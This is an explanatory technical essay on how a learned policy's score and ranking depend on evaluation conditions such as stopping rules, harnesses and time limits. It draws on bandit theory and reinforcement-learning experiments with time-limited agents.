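# Testing a Learned Policy Under Its Training Conditions and Under the Conditions of Use

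## What the two evaluations measure

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed so far to its next action. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as "a mapping from states to actions". A thermostat follows a policy that an engineer wrote by hand. A robot arm that imitates human demonstrations and a language model that edits code by issuing commands both follow learned policies. Their behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure sets.

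To optimise a policy is to search for the version with the highest expected score. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes that score as the sum of the rewards collected over a run, averaged over everything that chance can change, such as the starting point and the way the environment responds. The average has no value until someone fixes what the runs look like. How long do they last? Which problems come up, and how often? Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the expected return two arguments, the policy and the collection of environments in which it acts. Widening the second argument to cover everything around the policy gives the notation

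J(policy, conditions) = the expected score of that policy when it runs under those conditions.

Training searches for the policy that maximises J(policy, training conditions). This objective includes no other conditions, so training does not favour policies that would do well under them. If the trained policy does well under other conditions, it is because they have enough in common with the training conditions.

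"Conditions" covers the inputs that reach the policy, the rule that ends a run, the number of attempts, the tools, the people who use the system, and the grader that scores a finished run. Changing any of these can change the score even if the policy stays the same. For example, a policy that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time (a measure called pass@5). The grader can also affect the score. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The grading code had been rejecting valid solutions, and after repairs that centred on that code, the pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to over 50%. Computing resources matter too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding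 evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points on the same benchmark between the set-ups with the most and least resources. Users can matter most of all. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) discusses a trial in which language models identified the right medical condition 95% of the time from complete written cases, but 34% of the time when members of the public consulted them.

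For language models, the line between the policy and the conditions is partly a matter of convention. A model acts through a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, enforces limits and controls whether it can stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes a benchmark score as B(M, H), for model M in harness H. This is J with one part of the conditions, the harness, shown explicitly. One could equally call the model and harness together the policy, since people use them together, and Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports results by pair. Either choice works as long as the score is reported with both the model and the harness named.

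### Three tests

Procgen, a suite of video games, helps distinguish three tests that people often confuse. A program generates each level of a game from a number called a seed. In the standard protocol, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, researchers train a policy for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels, then score it on the full range of levels.

Suppose first that they scored it on the same 200 levels. A policy that had merely stored the right moves for each level would do very well. Reinforcement learning researchers nevertheless relied on this kind of test for years. According to Kirk and colleagues, work on popular benchmarks evaluated policies in exactly the environment where they had trained, and these policies often failed when researchers changed only the random seed that sets up the run.

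Scoring the policy on fresh levels from the same generator is an in-distribution evaluation. Moves memorised from the training levels are of almost no use there. The drop in score from the training levels to the fresh ones is the generalisation gap, and a large gap suggests memorising. A small gap proves little by itself, since a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both and has a gap of zero. The fresh levels share the training levels' rules, appearance, time limit and scoring, so this evaluation does not measure how the policy would perform if any of those changed in use.

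A deployment evaluation tests the policy under the conditions in which people typically use it, so it estimates J(policy, conditions of use). A score on the training cases overestimates J(policy, training conditions), while a score on fresh cases from those conditions estimates it without bias. Adding more fresh cases makes that estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to J(policy, conditions of use).

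Policies that decide when to stop go through the same tests. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) examines rules for cutting short a language model's written reasoning. It randomly splits each set of questions in half 50 times, selects every rule on one half, and measures savings and accuracy on the other. This is almost purely an in-distribution evaluation. The spread across the 50 splits shows how much the results depend on how that set of questions is divided, but it is not a confidence interval, even for a new sample of the same kind. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), which studies a related family of stopping rules, recommends at least one further check on data from outside the development distribution, because a policy "can save the most precisely by halting where it should not."

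A deployment evaluation requires more than a change from the training conditions. *Contextualize Me* (2022) gives the example of a policy that learns to reach goals at certain distances over ground with certain levels of friction. A tester could then try friction levels between those used in training, goals further away, or familiar distances on more slippery ground, and each of these tests measures something different. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) scores the same trained agents with no faults in their environment, with faults at two different rates, with types of fault that were absent from training, and with a fault on the first attempt of every write request. Each agent therefore gets at least five scores. Which of them predicts performance in use depends on how often such faults occur in the users' systems, which laboratory testing cannot show.

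*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) shows how much a policy's error on held-out demonstrations can disagree with its success on a robot. The paper trained four kinds of policy to imitate human demonstrations on a low-cost robot arm. Held-out error was a good guide to when training could end, but the configuration with the lowest held-out error performed worst on the physical robot. On the robot, a policy's earlier movements affected its later inputs, and the measure also changed from prediction error to task success, so the result cannot be attributed to changed inputs alone. It is still a reason for caution when choosing between finished policies by their held-out error.

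### How a run ends

Of all the conditions, the stopping rule is the one that people most easily leave out of a description. There are four common kinds.

A fixed budget ends the run after a set amount of time, steps, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or attempts. Under the policy's own choice, the run ends when the policy takes an action that means "finished". With a confidence threshold, the run ends when a measure of certainty passes a preset level, as when a doctor orders tests until one diagnosis is at least 95% likely. Someone can change that level without retraining the policy. With outside interruption, something other than the policy ends the run, possibly earlier than expected, and the result is whatever the policy has produced by then.

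A policy may need to behave differently under a fixed budget than under an unexpected interruption, even if both runs end at the same minute. The exam candidate knows when time will run out and can leave checking until last, but the cook doesn't know and would do better to have something edible ready early.

Training objectives already contain an assumption of this sort, sometimes unintentionally. Many algorithms multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Murphy points out that this amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the policy learns as though its runs will last on the order of 100 steps. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. An engineer may choose 0.99 because training is stable at that value, but the choice is also a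 guess about how long users will wait.

Actual runs mix the rules for when a run ends. On Terminal-Bench, an agent may stop as soon as it considers the task done, and a timeout ends the run otherwise. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed trials on the repaired version of the benchmark ended in a timeout. The share was 68% in the Claude Code harness and 18% in Gemini CLI, even though the nominal rule was the same. Different models ran in each harness, so the harness may not be the only cause of the difference.

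### Level gaps and rank reversals

Moving from the training conditions to the conditions of use can change a policy's score and its rank relative to other policies. The level gap is policy A's score under the training conditions minus its score under the conditions of use, or J(A, training conditions) − J(A, conditions of use). A rank reversal occurs when A scores higher than policy B under one set of conditions and lower under the other.

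A level gap matters to someone who is deciding whether to use a policy at all or who has promised a customer a certain accuracy. It may not matter to someone choosing between policies A and B, because if both lose 20 points in use, the better one is still better. In a reversal, the policy that scores higher on the test does worse in use, so a buyer who relies on the test picks the wrong one.

In image classification, at least, large gaps in accuracy without reversals in ranking are common. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that classifiers' accuracy does not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but their ranking mostly does. The ranking held even on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from the standard ImageNet in everything but size. This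 is strong evidence, but a classifier looks at each image once and answers, and the studies did not stop one model early while letting another run longer.

For agents that take many steps, the evidence is less reassuring and less clear. Zhang and colleagues ran three models of similar strength in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, with a 50-step limit throughout. They could compare each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, which gave nine chances for the order to flip, and it flipped in six. In the clearest case, GLM-5.1 trailed Kimi K2.6 by 56.5% to 59.0% in the middle harness and led by 65.5% to 60.5% in the most elaborate one. Three of the six flips depend on a lead of half a point, which is a single attempt over two runs of 100 tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs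 on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from one pass through the tasks varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that harnesses change scores, since GLM-5.1 gained 13 points from the simplest to the most elaborate, but weak evidence that they change how models rank.

Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found smaller effects on the score. Across three harnesses and 50 tasks, a given model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points, while the number of tokens it used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Such a difference in token use affects the score only when the budget is tight.

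In a hypothetical example, policy A was trained under a one-hour limit and policy B under a ten-hour limit. Each policy has a score curve, which gives its expected score as a function of when it stops. A's curve is nearly flat and B's is steep. A user stops the run after one hour with probability p and otherwise lets it continue for ten hours.

| Policy | Stop at 1 hour | Stop at 10 hours | Average if p = 0.2 | Average if p = 0.9 |
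|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 54 | 50.5 |
| B | 30 | 80 | 70 | 35 |

If p is the share of users who stop at one hour, A's average score in use is 50p + 55(1 − p) = 55 − 5p, and B's is 30p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 50p. A is better when 55 − 5p > 80 − 50p, which means p > 5/9, or about 56%. A scores 20 points higher in a test run only at one hour, but if only 20% of users stop that early, choosing A over B lowers the average score by 16 points. B scores higher in a test run only at ten hours, but it is the wrong choice if more than 5/9 of users stop at one hour.

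Both policies score higher in ten-hour use than in the one-hour test, so someone who looked only for a drop in performance might conclude that the test was somewhat conservative.

The calculation assumes that p is the same for both policies. It may not be, because users watch the output as they wait, and more of them will give up on B if its output looks poor after an hour. If 20% of A's users stop at one hour, A averages 54, and B falls behind once more than 52% of its users stop then. The crossing of the two curves is enough to make a reversal possible in this example, though establishing the general conditions requires a proof.

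### What the in-distribution test is good for

The in-distribution test is still the right check on whether the optimisation worked. If a policy scores badly on fresh cases under its own training conditions, something went wrong in training. A poor result in the field could not show this, because the changed conditions might equally be at fault. The test is also easy to repeat, which is necessary because scores vary by several points from run to run.

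Heavy reuse also degrades such tests more slowly than one might fear. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than one hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions to be scored on one held-out set, and a second, untouched set decides the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first set.

Data from use can make systems hard to compare. Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report how often the automated system disengaged. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) object to ranking the companies by that rate, because each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. The rate therefore reflects both the quality of the system and the difficulty of the driving. A benchmark at least gives every system the same test. NIST, the US standards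 agency, covers the two kinds of evaluation in separate documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance on benchmarks, and a framework that NIST (2026) announced in August addresses real-world impact.

A coding test run in a sealed copy of the working environment reproduces the files and tools, but not how long a user is willing to wait. The time limit can affect how harnesses compare. Buchanan and colleagues found that at Terminal-Bench's default limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in a plainer one called Terminus-2, and that most of the difference went away when they extended the limit up to 32-fold. Raman and colleagues, who think benchmarks are necessary but insufficient in medicine, therefore seem too generous when they write that evaluations are representative of deployment in fields such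 as coding, where tests can run in a sealed copy.

Benchmark designers can respond by setting limits so loose that they hardly matter. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then chose settings that would not affect the final scores. This suits a test of what an agent can do when time is not short. In the example above, it would mean testing only at ten hours. Scoring each run at one hour as well would cost little more, and the designers would then need only p from the users.

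## Proofs that the best policy depends on when it is stopped

Suppose that a policy has no information about when its run will end, and that the time of stopping does not depend on anything the policy does. Let w(t) be the probability that the run stops at time t, and let s(t) be the policy's score curve. Its expected score is then

J = the sum over all t of w(t) × s(t),

which is an average of the points on the curve, weighted by how often runs stop there. Changing the stopping rule changes only the weights. The curve stays the same, because a policy that cannot tell when it will stop behaves the same way up to that moment in every case.

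For two policies A and B, let d(t) be A's score at time t minus B's. A's lead is the average of d(t) under the same weights. If d(t) is never negative, no weights can make that average negative, so B cannot overtake A. The ranking can therefore reverse only if A is ahead at some stopping times and behind at others. In that case, it does reverse between a rule that always stops the run at a time when A is ahead and one that always stops it when B is ahead.

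Most changes between a test and actual use are less extreme than that. The total variation distance measures their size. It is half the sum of |w_use(t) − w_test(t)| over all t, which equals the smallest share of runs whose stopping times would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The worst case for A is that each of those runs moves from the time when d is highest to the time when d is lowest. Such a move costs A the range of d, R = max d − min d, on every run that moves. A lead of L in the test therefore survives if

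total variation distance < L / R.

In the earlier example, A led B by 20 points at one hour and trailed by 25 at ten hours, so R = 45. A test at one hour gives L = 20, so A stays ahead in use if the distance between test and use is below 20/45, or 4/9. If a share p of users stop at one hour, that distance is 1 − p, so A stays ahead when p > 5/9, as before.

This condition is exact when there are only two stopping times, but it can be far too cautious when there are more, so failing the check is not evidence of a reversal. For example, if A also led by 20 points at two hours, and every user stopped at two hours instead of one, the distance would be at its maximum of 1 but the lead would not change.

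Like the earlier calculation, the derivation fails if one policy's users stop sooner than the other's. Suppose A scores 35 at one hour and 85 at ten, while B scores 30 and 80, so A is better at both times. If A's early drafts look finished, so that 40% of its users stop at one hour against 20% of B's, and the rest stop at ten, then A averages 65 and B averages 70, which reverses the ranking even though the scores never cross.

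### When the policy knows its budget

A policy that receives its remaining budget as an input can act differently depending on that budget, starting with its first step. Its one-hour run may therefore not match the first hour of its ten-hour run, so a tester must measure its score curve with a separate run at each budget rather than with snapshots of one long run. The averaging formula still holds for scores measured this way.

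The best policy that knows its budget does at least as well as the best one that does not, since it could ignore the information. In the example, a policy that behaved like A when given one hour and like B when given ten would average 50p + 80(1 − p), which is 63.3 at p = 5/9, where A and B both average 52.2. But a policy has to learn to use this input. If every training run had the same budget, as is common in reinforcement learning, the training score does not depend on what the policy would do with a different budget.

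### Earning along the way or answering at the end

The crossing curves so far have been hypothetical. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) proves which kind of policy performs best, if the run is long enough, in a problem about slot machines, known in American slang as one-armed bandits.

A player faces K machines. Machine i pays a random amount between 0 and 1, with an unknown average μ_i. In each round the player pulls one machine, sees what it pays, and names the machine to recommend if the game ends there. An outside signal may then end the game. A method for playing consists of a rule for which machine to pull and a rule for which to recommend.

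Let μ* be the average payment of the best machine. There are two ways to score a method after n rounds.

- Cumulative regret, R_n, adds up μ* − μ_i over the machines pulled in all n rounds. It measures what the player lost by not pulling the best machine every time.
- Simple regret, r_n, is μ* − μ_i for the recommended machine alone. The payments during the game do not count.

Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with medical trials and cosmetics. In a trial for a severe disease, cumulative regret is the right measure because every patient who gets the worse treatment is a loss. A company testing face creams should use simple regret, since it cares about the cream it ends up selling. Their interest came from programs that play Go. These programs used methods designed for low cumulative regret to select which moves to simulate, although simulating a bad move takes no more computing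 time than a good one.

The standard method for low cumulative regret is UCB (upper confidence bound). In round t it pulls the machine with the highest index, which is the machine's average payment so far plus a bonus of √(α ln t / pulls so far). The constant α sets how much the method explores. A machine with few pulls has a large bonus, so UCB never stops trying it, but an inferior machine gets only on the order of ln n pulls in n rounds. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) explain in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, this keeps pseudo-regret, a slightly weaker form of cumulative regret, to logarithmic growth. UCB is also anytime, meaning that it does not require n in advance.

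Low cumulative regret helps keep simple regret low, up to a point. If the player recommends each machine with a probability equal to its share of the pulls, expected simple regret is exactly expected cumulative regret divided by n. For UCB, this ratio is on the order of (ln n)/n. Other ways of recommending can improve on this, but the main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues limits how much.

The theorem concerns machines that pay either 0 or 1. Suppose a method guarantees, for every set of such machines, that its expected cumulative regret is at most C × ε(n). Here ε(n) is some function of the number of rounds, such as ln n, and C may depend on the machines. Now take any set of at least three machines whose payout probabilities are all different and all below 1. Then there is a constant D and an ordering of the machines for which

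E[r_n] ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best machine and the second best. The slower the guaranteed growth of cumulative regret, the higher this floor under simple regret, whatever rule the player uses for the recommendation.

No positive lower bound on regret can hold for every ordering of the machines, because a player who always pulls and recommends machine 1 has zero regret when machine 1 is the best. The proof requires payout probabilities below 1 because it relies on the possibility that the best machine pays nothing for a while.

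The proof considers the case in which the best machine and the worst machine have both paid nothing in every pull so far, so the player's data do not distinguish the two. Averaged over the possible orderings, the player then recommends the best machine at most half the time, and any other recommendation falls short of the best by at least Δ, which gives the factor Δ/2.

It remains to show that the situation is not too rare. A machine with payout probability μ pays nothing in m pulls with probability (1 − μ)^m, so it is enough to show that m is small. The regret guarantee bounds m. If the best machine were replaced by one that never pays, the second-best machine would become the right choice, and each pull of the dead machine would add μ_2 to the expected regret. The guarantee covers this set of machines too, so the expected number of such pulls is at most C ε(n)/μ_2. By the same argument,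 the expected number of pulls of the worst machine is at most C ε(n)/(μ_2 − μ_K). A method that keeps its cumulative regret low can therefore pull a machine that seems dead only a few times, and it sometimes fails to discover that the machine is the best one.

With ε(n) = ln n, the lower bound becomes a constant times n^(−D), so the simple regret of UCB falls at best polynomially. Uniform sampling, which pulls the machines in rotation and recommends the one with the highest average, has a very high cumulative regret, but its simple regret falls exponentially.

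| Method | Pulls of each inferior machine in n rounds | Expected cumulative regret | Expected simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | order of ln n | order of ln n | at least β n^(−γα), for some ordering |
| Uniform sampling | about n/K | proportional to n | at most the sum of Δ_i e^(−Δ_i² ⌊n/K⌋) |

In the table, Δ_i is the gap between machine i and the best machine, and β and γ are constants that depend on the machines. No method can make simple regret fall faster than exponentially in general, because cumulative regret is never more than n, and setting ε(n) = n in the theorem gives an exponential lower bound. Raising the parameter α makes UCB explore more, which increases the bound on its cumulative regret and lowers the bound on its simple regret.

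### Why the order depends on the budget

A decaying exponential eventually falls below any polynomial, so uniform sampling has lower simple regret than UCB when n is large enough. The n required can be very large. For machines with payout probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and with C = 1, the formula in the proof gives D ≈ 2.85. After 100 rounds, the floor under UCB's simple regret is then about one ten-millionth, which is too low to matter in practice. Larger values of C lower it further. Bubeck and colleagues write that the theorem "should be interpreted as providing an asymptotic result only".

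For moderate n, they find that UCB is preferable. With many machines, uniform sampling gives each one few pulls, while UCB soon concentrates on the few that might be best. They support this partly by comparing upper bounds on the two methods' regret, which is weak evidence, since a method with a worse bound need not perform worse. Their simulations provide more direct evidence. In two experiments with 20 machines, each averaged over 10,000 repetitions, neither method was clearly better at first, and in one of them uniform sampling did well for roughly the first 80 rounds. After that, UCB did better. The plots end before uniform sampling becomes the better method again, because by then simple regret is often too small for the computer to represent.

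The proof establishes which method leads after a very long run, and the simulations suggest that UCB leads earlier. The proof is therefore of little use to someone who recommends a machine after a few hundred rounds, and UCB may well be the better choice for them, even though it is optimised for the wrong score.

For a fixed n and the worst possible set of machines, uniform sampling has a simple regret of at most about 2√(K ln K / n), and UCB has a bound on the order of √(αK ln n / n). These bounds are nearly the same. The large difference appears only when the machines stay fixed while n grows.

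### Stopping at a deadline or stopping when sure

Simple regret is small when the player picks a machine that is almost the best. In a related line of research, only naming the best machine counts as correct. This problem has two versions, which differ in who decides when to stop, and *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) describes both. Under a fixed budget, the player knows the number of pulls T in advance and tries to minimize the probability of a wrong answer. Under fixed confidence, the player chooses when to stop and tries to use as few pulls as possible on average, while keeping the probability of a wrong answer at or below some δ on every set of machines.

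The rewards used to train a policy show the difference most clearly. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to choose queries and then name an answer. In the fixed-budget task, the reward is zero at every step except the last, when it equals the probability of the most likely answer given the data. In the fixed-confidence task, each query earns a reward of −1, and the policy can also choose to stop. Stopping earns a reward of λ times the probability of the most likely answer, and training adjusts λ until the policy is right often enough.

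With λ = 100, for example, a query is worth making if it raises that probability by more than one percentage point on average, or if it makes later queries useful enough to compensate. The policy should therefore stop early on an easy problem. A fixed-budget policy gets no reward for finishing early, so it has no reason to leave queries unused. Russo and colleagues train a separate model for each regime because the reward functions differ. This choice does not show how much worse either model would do under the other's stopping rule. They also test one fixed-confidence model, with the same stopping rule, on bandit problems drawn from moderately different distributions, and its accuracy and stopping times hardly change.

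*Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) proves that the loss can be arbitrarily large. For example, three machines might have payout probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 − g, where g is small. Machine 1 is clearly not the best, but machines 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart, so the optimal fixed-confidence method gives machine 1 a share of the pulls on the order of only g². If machine 1 actually has a payout probability of 0.6, and so is the best, but an unlucky start makes it look like a 0.4 machine, the method almost stops pulling it and may well recommend machine 2 at the deadline.

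The probability of this mistake falls exponentially as T grows, but at a rate at most on the order of g², which can be arbitrarily close to zero even though machine 1 is better than the others by at least 0.1. Under fixed confidence, the same unlucky start does little harm, because the run continues while machines 2 and 3 remain hard to separate, and occasional pulls of machine 1 correct the error. Such starts are rare, so the extra pulls barely raise the average length of a run.

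The two settings also differ in whether a single best method exists. For fixed confidence, Garivier and Kaufmann found a method, Track-and-Stop, that needs the fewest possible pulls on every set of machines in the limit as δ goes to zero. Degenne proved that no fixed-budget method achieves the best possible rate on every set of machines, even with two machines that pay 0 or 1. For normally distributed payments, his proof needed about 380 billion machines. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, reduced that number to three and extended the result to a wide family of payment distributions.

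Goldberger's benchmark is a player who knows each machine's average payment in advance and gives each machine a fixed share of the pulls, chosen to suit those averages. For any method, there is a set of K machines on which its error probability falls at no more than 1/(1 + ln(K)/8) times the benchmark's rate. With three machines and normally distributed payments, a sharper version of the bound gives a shortfall of about 15%. The proof builds several sets of machines that look alike at first but need heavy sampling of different machines, so no single division of the pulls suits them all. A ranking of fixed-budget methods can therefore depend on which machines the tester picks. It is hard to find a method that beats even uniform sampling on every set of machines, and Qin asked in *Open Problem* (2023) whether any other fixed-budget method is at least as good on all of them. In the fixed-confidence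 setting, optimal methods are at least as good as uniform sampling on every set.

### How much can be converted

A method designed for one stopping rule can still be useful under another. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper that turns a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one. The wrapper splits the budget into equal stages and runs the method in each, starting with a very strict permitted error probability δ and relaxing it from stage to stage. If the method has not stopped by itself when a stage's budget runs out, the wrapper cuts it off and starts the next stage. The first answer the method returns without being cut off becomes the final answer. With a budget of 1,600 pulls and settings that produce four stages, each stage has 400 pulls, and δ could go from 1/256 to 1/16, 1/4 and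 finally 1/2.

Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the converted method needs at most logarithmically more samples than the original to reach a given accuracy. This is consistent with the three-machine example, because the fixed-confidence method there runs until the deadline without a wrapper, whereas the wrapper discards runs that have not reached a conclusion and tries again with a lower standard. The settings still differ. Carpentier and Locatelli, in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016), proved that on some problems a logarithmic penalty under a fixed budget is unavoidable. A logarithmic factor is small in theory, but it can easily decide which of two similar methods performs better.

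Sequential Halving, a popular fixed-budget method, behaves differently from the start depending on its budget. It divides the pulls equally among several stages and discards the worse half of the remaining machines after each. With 8 machines and a budget of 240, it pulls each machine 10 times, then the best four 20 times each, then the best two 40 times each, so the two finalists get 70 pulls each in total. With a budget of 2,400, it pulls every machine 100 times before discarding any. If someone interrupts that run after 240 pulls, the method has only sampled uniformly, giving each machine about 30 pulls.

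Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, give a version that does not require the budget as an input and has the same guarantees, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They also point out that certifying an answer is sometimes infeasible. In a contest to find the funniest caption for a cartoon, for example, there may be too few ratings for any meaningful guarantee. A fixed-confidence method would then be of little use, but a method that returns its best guess can still find a good caption.

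### What a proof leaves open

These theorems show that score curves can cross, and that for bandits they eventually must, but they don't show how often the curves of real systems cross. Uniform sampling overtakes UCB after a number of rounds that depends on the gaps between the machines' average payouts, which the player does not know. Each payout is also independent, and the machines never change, whereas an agent that edits code changes the files it will work on next.

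To check the total variation condition for two systems, a tester needs their scores at several stopping times and records of when users stop.

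## Experiments with agents trained under time limits

Unlike the player in the bandit proofs, a walking robot changes its own situation with every movement, so a time limit can affect how it should move long before time runs out. In a simulator, an experimenter can vary the limit and keep everything else the same.

### Episodes, returns and bootstrapping

Reinforcement learning usually divides practice into episodes. The agent, meaning the system that acts, begins in some starting state, acts until something ends the episode, and then begins again. An episode may end because of an event in the task, such as a robot falling over, or because the experimenter has set a limit of T steps. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards. With a limit of T steps it is

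G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1) R_T.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguish two reasons for setting a time limit in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In some tasks the limit is part of the task, and the agent should do as well as it can within T steps. In others the task could go on indefinitely, and the experimenter cuts episodes short only so that the agent practises in more varied situations.

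The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. Many algorithms learn an estimate of it, written v̂, by bootstrapping. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, they move the estimate for s towards a target of r + γv̂(s′). The term γv̂(s′) stands in for all the later rewards, so the agent can learn from a step before the episode ends. If the robot has fallen at s′, no rewards follow and the target is just r. Pardo and colleagues studied what the target should be when time runs out while the robot is still upright.

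### The Last Moment problem

Their simplest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump to B and earn 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there subtracts 1 from its total. With k steps left, including the current one, jumping earns a total of 1 − (k − 1) = 2 − k. That is 1 on the last step, 0 on the one before and −8 with ten steps left. The best plan is to stay until the last step and then jump.

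An agent that observes only that it is in A cannot follow this plan, because it cannot tell the first step from the last. Pardo and colleagues write that the best it can do is stay in A whenever T is greater than 1. This is correct when T is 3 or more, but when T is 2, an agent that jumps with probability 1/2 at each step does slightly better, averaging 1/4.

An agent that counts its steps can learn, under a limit of ten, to jump on the tenth. It then scores 0 in a run of nine steps, 1 in a run of ten, 0 in a run of eleven and −1 in a run of twelve. An agent that always stays scores 0 throughout. A test at ten steps therefore picks the jumping agent, although it does worse than the staying agent in every run of twelve steps or more. Pardo and colleagues give their agents the number of steps remaining instead of the number elapsed, which also works when the limit varies. Giving agents this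 number does not help if someone ends or extends the run without warning.

### The hopping robot

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for every time step on which it has not fallen. Pardo and colleagues trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm, under a limit of 300 time steps. When its inputs included the remaining time, the robot learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end. The leap adds distance but, according to Pardo and colleagues, would lead to a fall if the simulation continued.

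The leap is good behaviour for a task that really ends at 300 steps, but the time limit alone did not produce it. Standard PPO, without the remaining time as an input, never learned to leap and was less stable in training. With γ = 1, it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus. Across 19 simulated control tasks, adding the remaining time as an input significantly improved PPO's scores under the training limit.

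For tasks without a real limit, Pardo and colleagues propose partial-episode bootstrapping. The rules differ in the target they give for a step with reward r that leads to state s′:

| What happens after the step | Standard rule | With remaining time as an input | Partial-episode bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode continues | r + γv̂(s′) | r + γv̂(s′, steps left) | r + γv̂(s′) |
| The robot falls | r | r | r |
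| The time limit arrives | r | r | r + γv̂(s′) |

The standard rule and partial-episode bootstrapping differ only in the bottom row. Suppose an ordinary hop earns 1 and γ is 0.99, so a robot that can hop for ever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose also that a leap earns 2 but leaves the robot about to hit the ground, a state worth roughly 0. At the time limit, the first two rules give the leap a target of 2 and the hop a target of 1. Partial-episode bootstrapping still gives the leap about 2, but gives the hop 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Training then favours staying upright, although the agent never experiences what comes after the limit.

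The standard rule also distorts the estimates for earlier steps. Without the remaining time as an input, the same upright posture has a target of 1 at the limit and a much higher target at any other time, and the algorithm learns their average. This has the same effect as lowering the discount factor. If one visit in 300 falls at the limit, the estimate v settles where v = 1 + 0.99 × (299/300) × v, at about 75 instead of 100. With a 50-step limit, it would settle at about 34.

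Pardo and colleagues tested partial-episode bootstrapping by training Hopper and a two-legged walker on 300-step episodes and letting the test runs last up to a million steps. It clearly beat standard PPO, including a version trained with a 1,000-step limit. Hopper needed only 200-step episodes to learn to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. Partial-episode bootstrapping again did far better in a task where a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes in that task lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000.

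These comparisons are convincing because the agents differ in little besides how they treat timeouts. But hopping is repetitive, so 200 steps contain nearly every situation that a million steps will. A task whose later situations differ from its early ones would be harder, because bootstrapping from the last state works only if v̂ is accurate there. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states for that reason.

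In a small grid world, one corner is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20, each move subtracts 1 point, and training episodes last three steps. An agent that sees the remaining time heads for the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping always heads for the 50-point corner. If both start more than three moves from either goal, the bootstrapping agent loses 3 points in a three-step run and the time-aware agent loses none. If the run continues, the bootstrapping agent collects the 50 points. An agent trained with the standard rule heads for the nearest goal even when it cannot arrive in time, which is not the best policy for either three-step runs or longer ones.

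The same mistake can affect tests as well as training. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a "truncation bias" in evaluating robot arms. If a tester counts every timed-out attempt as one that would never have succeeded, the policy looks worse than it is. The paper proposes the same remedy, bootstrapping from estimated values.

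### Training for one length and testing at others

In *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020) studied agents that explore without any task reward. Their method trains a policy to spread its visits as evenly as possible over the states it can reach within T steps. They measured the spread by its entropy, which is highest when the visits are even. They then tested each policy over a different number of steps, h.

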